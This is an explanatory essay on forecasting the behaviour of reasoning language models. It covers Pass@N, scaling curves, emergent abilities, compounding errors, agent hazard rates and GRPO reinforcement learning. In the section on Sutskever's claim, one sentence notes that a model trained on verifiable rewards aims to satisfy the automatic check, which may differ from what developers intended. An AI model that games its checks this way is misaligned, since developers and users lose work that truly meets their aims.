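# Why reasoning in large language models is hard to predict, and how forecasters and evaluators can cope

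## What reasoning models are and what it means to predict one

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were among the first, and models of this kind brought large gains in mathematics, programming and scientific questions. Developers, independent testers and governments want to know in advance what the next model will do. This has proved hard, partly because "predicting a model" covers several tasks that call for different evidence.

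### From base model to reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust the parameters until it predicts well what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with contributors from over 30 countries, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training.

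A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference it makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer on the grounds that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing the coffee bean.

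Telling an ordinary model to think for longer does not achieve much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in an essay on reasoning models that systems such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains of thought, however cleverly users prompted them. The advance in reasoning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For R1, DeepSeek rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, not the steps, and the model still learned to write long, useful chains of reasoning.

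### Spending computation on an answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish two ways to use it. The model can reason longer before answering or make many separate attempts at the same problem. Search procedures combine the two.

The effect of repeated attempts has a simple formula. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

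Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots this curve for p = 0.04. With the same model, the chance of at least one success is 4% for one attempt, 34% for ten, 87% for fifty and 98% for a hundred.

On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, Pass@N is the average of these curves, and the average can behave very differently from any one of them. The same paper gives a hypothetical example with two sets of probabilities for solving three problems, which can be thought of as two models taking the same test. The first model solves the problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model leads by 53% to 13% on Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but the formula puts the two level at about ten attempts. At a hundred attempts, the second model reaches nearly 100%, while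 the first reaches only 70% because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt of solving one of the problems.

Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average accuracy into the formula, instead of calculating each problem separately, always overestimates the success rate when the chances differ from problem to problem. For the model with 53% accuracy, this shortcut predicts near-certain success within twenty attempts, but the true figure is 67%.

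Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same divergence in real data from the Pythia family of language models, which attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. The remaining failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, as the formula requires, but the average across all the problems fell only as a power law, which is far slower. This happened because most of the remaining failures came from a small number of problems that the models had a tiny chance of solving.

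Pass@N measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at least once in N attempts. It does not measure how often a user will receive the right answer, because something must first recognise that answer among the attempts, as a test suite does for code. Without such a check, a system may return its most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that when that answer is wrong, further attempts only make the system more likely to return it.

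### Three things to predict, and four ways to fall short

Predicting a reasoning model can mean predicting what it will write for a particular problem, the average score a model will reach with more resources, or the date by which models will gain some ability.

Forecasters usually predict average scores with a scaling curve, a fitted formula that relates performance to a resource. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls roughly in proportion to M^−α. Here M is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers estimate from data. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a fifth. Extrapolating the curve to models larger than those used to fit it can predict their loss well, but not which problems they will solve. A smooth fall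 in loss also does not guarantee a smooth rise in test scores. Some studies have reported sudden jumps in scores, though researchers dispute whether these jumps are real.

A scaling curve alone can't predict when an AI will reach a given ability, because the curve has computation on its axis, not time. Epoch AI's essay, for instance, gives odds of roughly 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI will be able to take an arbitrary mathematical statement and find a proof or disproof within 30 days, more reliably than any individual human mathematician. To set such odds, a forecaster also has to judge how fast laboratories will add computing power and improve their methods. If that judgment is wrong, the date could be off by years even if the curve is exactly right.

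In all three cases, the evidence normally comes from a test on a smaller scale than what it is supposed to predict. The tested model may have fewer parameters or less training than the future one, it may be allowed fewer tokens or attempts per answer, or the tasks may be easier than those that matter.

These shortfalls mislead in different ways. A tight testing budget can hide an ability the model already has. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.04, a tester who allows ten attempts will see no success about two times in three. A short training run, by contrast, leaves the model without abilities it could gain from more training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning of R1, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training, so longer runs had plenty of room to improve on R1's results.

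The effect of model size on the consistency of errors can also depend on task difficulty. Hägele and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters, on a general-knowledge benchmark. Larger models scored better at every difficulty level, and scores improved fastest on the hardest questions. As size increased, the remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent across attempts, while those on the hardest questions stayed as inconsistent as before or became more so, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. A tester who had only the easy questions would have wrongly predicted more consistent errors on the hardest ones.

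### Sutskever's claim

The best-known statement that reasoning makes AI harder to predict comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In December 2024, he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and said of a system that reasons, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Reuters, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He called familiar deep learning "very predictable" (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). He seems to have meant that earlier systems reproduce human intuition, the judgements people make in a fraction of a second, so people can readily guess the results. As evidence, he said that the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players.

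Alongside the chess example, Reuters gave another, move 37 by AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Reuters apparently added this example itself, since a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, includes only the chess. According to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, AlphaGo learned plausible moves from the games of human experts, improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and searched ahead along the most promising lines during a match. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

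The move was unpredictable, but the outcome of the game may not have been. Against Sutskever's argument we can set an older one from *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky could not say what move Garry Kasparov would make in a given position, and would have guessed the same move for a lesser grandmaster. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he could predict that the game would end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. He compares this to being driven to the airport in a strange city, where a passenger cannot foresee a single turn but can still be confident of arriving, provided that the driver wants to get there, plans competently and knows the city.

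Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, explains why you should be unable to predict every move of a better chess player. If you always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play, you could play at least as well by copying it. The principle concerns prediction without machine aid, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it. It also doesn't apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where a person can already play perfectly.

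A bad player can be unpredictable too. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, objected that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to anticipate, and loses. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* addresses this objection with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the same probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecasts for the two programs are identical for each move but differ for the game, because a surprising move is probably a good one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does.

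Reasoning models might be unpredictable in either way, and Hägele and colleagues offer a method for telling which. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning. Because harder questions draw longer reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

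The unpredictability here is of RandomBlue's kind, with failures that scatter and have no deeper plan behind them, so the finding gives Sutskever only qualified support. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt that happens to run long may therefore be a sign of trouble that long reasoning didn't cause. Incoherence also measures the share of error due to variance, not the amount. A model that cuts its error from 0.4 to 0.1 while that share rises from 50% to 80% has become more incoherent, even though its scattered error has dropped from 0.2 to 0.08.

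Sutskever's claim therefore concerns what a model will do with a single problem, and it applies more to the reasoning steps than to the final answer. If a strong model is given an equation with one solution, the safest prediction is that it will find that solution, though nobody can predict the steps it will take. The claim has more force when the task is to write a proof or a program, because many different outputs would count as success.

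This argument has much less force against predictions of an average score, which do not require anyone to foresee a chain of thought. They require some knowledge of the model's aims and skill, just as the airport passenger needed some knowledge of the driver's. For a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the aim is roughly to produce whatever the automatic check accepts, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Knowledge of the model's skill has to come from tests, which can be too small in various ways.

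The claim has no direct bearing on when capabilities will arrive. Hassabis recalls that AlphaGo's victory came a decade before many experts thought possible. Those experts had misjudged how quickly programs would improve at Go, a mistake that had nothing to do with move 37. Bengio and colleagues are also describing uncertainty about how strong a system will be when they write that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably". That uncertainty would remain even if every one of the system's moves were easy to guess.

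## Why steady gains per step can produce sudden gains on whole tasks

A model can get slightly better at each step of a long task and, as a result, much better at the task as a whole. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then

P(success) = p^n

At 100 steps, a model with p = 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time. On a test of single steps the two would look nearly identical. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the task length H at which the success rate falls to some level s:

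H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999. In this range, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model handle tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate.

Task length can therefore keep doubling while gains in single-step accuracy shrink. To go from completing 64-step tasks half the time to completing 128-step tasks half the time, a model must raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. The next doubling takes another quarter of a percentage point. Someone watching a benchmark of short questions would think progress had nearly stopped, but over the same two doublings, success on a 100-step task would rise from 34% to 58% and then to 76%.

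### The emergence debate

Researchers ran into this problem before reasoning models existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and calls them emergent. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Prompting for a chain of thought also helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters.

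One of their cases shows that flat results across model sizes can mislead. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they proposed a different design. But PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google later trained with the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance.

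Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve steadily at the individual steps without raising its score until it gets nearly all of them right. On six emergent tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label.

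Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring was the main cause of sudden gains. As models grow, loss per token falls smoothly, so the probability p of getting one token right, which is exp(−loss), rises smoothly. If the answer is L tokens long and must match exactly, accuracy is roughly p^L. This is p^n again, with tokens as the steps, and it rises sharply when the answer is long. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives about L(1 − p), which changes gradually.

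"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can make steady gains look sudden, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of tokens that would need changing. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matches, at rates too low for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two of the 39 scoring methods, exact match and all-or-nothing marking of multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

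The argument is convincing for arithmetic, though it treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. It is weaker for multiple choice, where answers are too short for errors to accumulate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at intervals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese exam, all three models did no better than random guessing until their pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, after which they improved. They showed a similar threshold on school mathematics problems.

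Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability the model gave to the correct option. This measure has no cut-off, yet the threshold remained. The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, improved before the threshold. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, for instance by spreading probability more evenly across the options instead of being confidently wrong.

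Later reviews also accept only part of the metric explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks where performance still jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs.

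Even where the metric explanation is right, the jump matters to users, because a person who needs a correct sum has little use for one with four out of five digits right. Forecasters can use the explanation to predict when models will be able to complete whole tasks, by scoring small models step by step and calculating from those scores. This would have failed on the exams that Du and colleagues studied, because the performance of the smaller or less trained models gave little sign of the later improvement.

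### Chance between training runs

Studies of scaling usually plot one trained model at each size, which hides the effect of chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

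At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one network per size could easily have reported a sudden new ability. On a similar counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sharp jump and another produced an almost straight line.

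This differs from the metric explanation, because Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each network by a continuous measure, its worst loss on any token of the answer. Some runs learned the skill once the networks had three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded and the most common score jumped.

To see whether this happens in real language models, they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and retrained it from 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near 0% because they had not relearned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Nearly all the 1.5-billion-parameter versions reached that level on the same mixture. General training loss did not split this way, so forecasters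 could not have predicted the split from a scaling curve for loss.

If 30 of 100 runs learn a skill perfectly and the other 70 do not learn it at all, the average score is 30%, but no model scores 30%. A developer who can afford only one large run needs to know the probability that it will succeed, which a curve through averages does not show. It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models, because the networks were small, the Qwen models were only partly restarted from scratch, and the skill that separated them was largely answering in the right format. Repeating a frontier training run 80 times to check would cost far too much.

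### Errors that a reasoning model can repair

The formula p^n treats every mistake as final. A reasoning model can go back over its work, so what counts is the rate of mistakes that survive. If the model errs on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its net error rate is e(1 − r), and

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

A made-up model that errs on 5% of steps shows how much depends on r.

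| Share of errors repaired | Net error rate | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 80% | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 98% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

If a model catches and fixes 98% of its mistakes instead of 80%, it can manage tasks ten times longer, even though it makes as many initial mistakes as before. But checking can also add errors. If the model wrongly "corrects" one sound step in a hundred, its net error rate will stay near 1% or above, however many real errors it catches.

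Some evidence suggests that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, have become better at repair. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, read 63 transcripts of failed runs. Newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which was more likely to repeat actions that had already failed. The sample is small and does not provide a repair rate for the formula.

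The assumption of independent steps also fails, as an experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet without reasoning even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

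Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier turns so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but past errors still lowered their accuracy. A likely reason is that pre-training teaches a model to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

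With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them away from continuing the pattern and toward getting the answer right. A simpler possibility is that they worked out each turn afresh because the record did not include their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason, which gives this explanation some support.

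Sinha and colleagues then tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. R1, which is built on it, managed more than 100. Among other models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors came at a constant rate, Claude Sonnet 4 would make one uncorrected error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800, or 99.95% accuracy per step against 99.99%. Real work differs from this task because it can have several correct plans and mistakes that are easy to undo.

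### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Most work does not divide into countable steps, but the time a person would need can take their place. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried this with METR's results on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call such a risk a constant hazard rate, and it makes success decay like a radioactive isotope:

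P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be reliable. The task length for 80% success should be about a third of the half-life, and the length for 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted human results badly. People had a half-life of about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them less than a 1% chance on a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

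Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so success rates are higher than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than the half-life and lower on shorter ones. The length of task that agents can complete with high reliability remains very uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but gives a task length for 99% success 20 times that of the Weibull.

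An agent's average failure rate across tasks can fall over time even if the rate within each task is constant, so the data do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and half have a half-life of 100 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. The average failure rate starts at about 4% a minute and falls towards 0.7%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard inside each task.

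Estimating the hazard from such a curve also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Ruiqi Zhao tested this using Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, and chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

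Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. Applying p^n to per-step accuracy measured on short tasks would therefore overestimate accuracy on longer tasks of this kind. Breaking up the work can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level for short tasks. In ordinary use, a person or program would first have to check that intermediate value.

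### How the decay changes with model size

These experiments give little evidence about how fast larger reasoning models improve on long problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. All belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models to imitate R1.

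They used four tasks whose size n they could adjust. The models had to add n numbers, decide whether a string of n brackets was properly nested, decide whether a string of n binary digits contained an even or odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of n numbers. The sizes ran from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each. To the results they fitted the curve

P(n) = P∞ + (P0 − P∞) · exp(−n/ν)

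P0 is the accuracy on a problem of size zero, and P∞ is the accuracy approached on very large problems, which may be chance. The decay scale ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. When P0 is 1 and P∞ is 0, the curve is p^n with p = exp(−1/ν).

The curve fitted well on addition, and ν rose from 26.4 for the smallest model to 363.5 for the largest. ν grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the size of a model makes ν about 1.6 times larger. Laber and colleagues call this diminishing returns because ν grows more slowly than the parameter count. The exponents for the other three tasks were also between 0 and 1.

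Even with diminishing returns, a smooth improvement in ν can look like a new ability on a test with long sums and a modest gain on a test with short ones. If we set P0 to 1 and P∞ to 0 for simplicity, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. With ten numbers, the figures would be 68% and 97%.

Correct answers grew longer as the problems grew, but larger models' correct answers were not systematically shorter than smaller models'. On the list task, doubling the problem size made answers 1.43 to 1.48 times as long, whatever the size of the model. Laber and colleagues suggest that an algorithm needs a certain number of operations however capable the model is, and that training rewards correctness but not brevity.

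The exponent of 0.69 comes from only five models, so it is not a general law of reasoning. DeepSeek built four of them from Qwen models and the largest from a Llama model, which divides text into tokens differently. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from that change. Laber and colleagues also stopped any answer that reached 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong, so part of the decay may reflect reasoning that never finished. On the bracket task, accuracy on very long strings settled near 50% for the larger models, the rate expected from guessing, but near zero for the smaller ones, which often gave no answer.

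The tasks are also much simpler than most real work. A short program can solve each one, the method is obvious from the start, and longer problems mostly require more of the same operation. In a long proof or software project, a model may have to find a new method halfway through, and its chance of finding one may not depend on length. An exponential fit also doesn't show that the risk of error per step was constant within an attempt. Laber and colleagues scored only final answers, and Ruiqi Zhao showed that such scores cannot distinguish errors that build up along the way from early steps that become harder when the problem is longer.

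## How reinforcement learning brings out strategies that small tests miss

A model can have a good method for a problem and use it so rarely that no ordinary test would show it. Because reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, a rare method can become the usual one over millions of attempts. It would then look like a new ability to someone who had tested only the base model. Researchers disagree about how much of what reasoning models do arises this way and how much is really new.

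### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many later studies also use. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain how it works. The training program takes a batch of problems and has the model attempt each one several times, 16 times in DeepSeek's case. It checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem by calculating an advantage:

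A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model help keep training stable.

If 8 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the 15 wrong attempts gets about −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

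The program doesn't identify which tokens led to the success. If the one right attempt began by trying small cases, trying small cases becomes more likely, and so does everything else the model wrote in that attempt. Over many problems, habits that help should turn up in successful attempts more often than habits that don't.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) presented R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without having it imitate worked solutions. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started work on R1 by collecting thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

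R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, and it checked its steps and tried alternatives more often. After about 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length rose sharply. A curve fitted to the earlier updates would not have predicted this jump, since the old limit had apparently been restricting the model's performance.

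At one point in training, the model also began to write "wait" much more often when rechecking its work. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies by itself.

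Critics replied that the behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and suggested verifying the problem. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it checked itself.

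Longer workings may also come from a bias in the training formula. Liu and colleagues point out that the GRPO formula, as they give it, divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed this bias, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer. Growth in length alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to think more carefully.

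The word "wait" is poor evidence too. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models which hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. In the OLMo-3 family, whose developers release every stage of training, "wait" became common during a late phase of pre-training that included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

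The exception among the 18 runs, General-Reasoner, is the most useful for forecasting. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the word appeared about 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times as often, and mostly at the start of a self-correction. Anyone who had read a few dozen of the base model's answers would almost certainly have concluded that it never did this.

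### Does training create reasoning or reweight it?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reweighting. It compares base or instruction-tuned models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on Pass@1, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

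A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's workings for 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound working for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's workings, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models find good reasoning more efficiently without extending the range of their reasoning. Training a small model to imitate a stronger one did extend that range, and they left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could too.

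*ProRL*, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model could solve more problems than its base model, particularly on tasks where the base model did badly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made from letters.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. Its benchmark, called DELTA or DELTA-Code, is based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for full solutions also made no progress, because every attempt in every group failed.

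Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved enough to produce an occasional full solution, and they went back to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%, so a forecaster who looked at step 400 would have thought the run had failed. The rate then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

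The method failed on a harder family of problems, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off without a single full solution. In another experiment, where the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls, it learned to combine skills that it had practised separately, solving 60–70% of some new combinations. But its success rate stayed near zero on cases that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as spotting that a ball's path repeats perfectly.

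The two sides agree more than they seem to, because whether a solution counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any solution. Saying that a base model can't solve a problem only means that it didn't solve it within a certain number of attempts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the points in a text where trained and base models diverge most. With one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens at these points had a probability below 1% in the base model, and with another the share was close to zero. At the level of individual tokens, then, training mostly favors options to which the base model already gave at least a 1% probability.

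But a solution may need several such choices in a row. Suppose it needs five, and the base model makes each of them 10% of the time. By the formula p^n, the model will find the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each choice to 80%, it will find the solution about a third of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but a test of a thousand attempts would almost certainly have missed the full solution. Something similar seems to have happened in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which studied the simplification of logic circuits. After training, Qwen3-4B could find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It could also apply the shortcuts it had learned to a kind of problem that had never required them during training.

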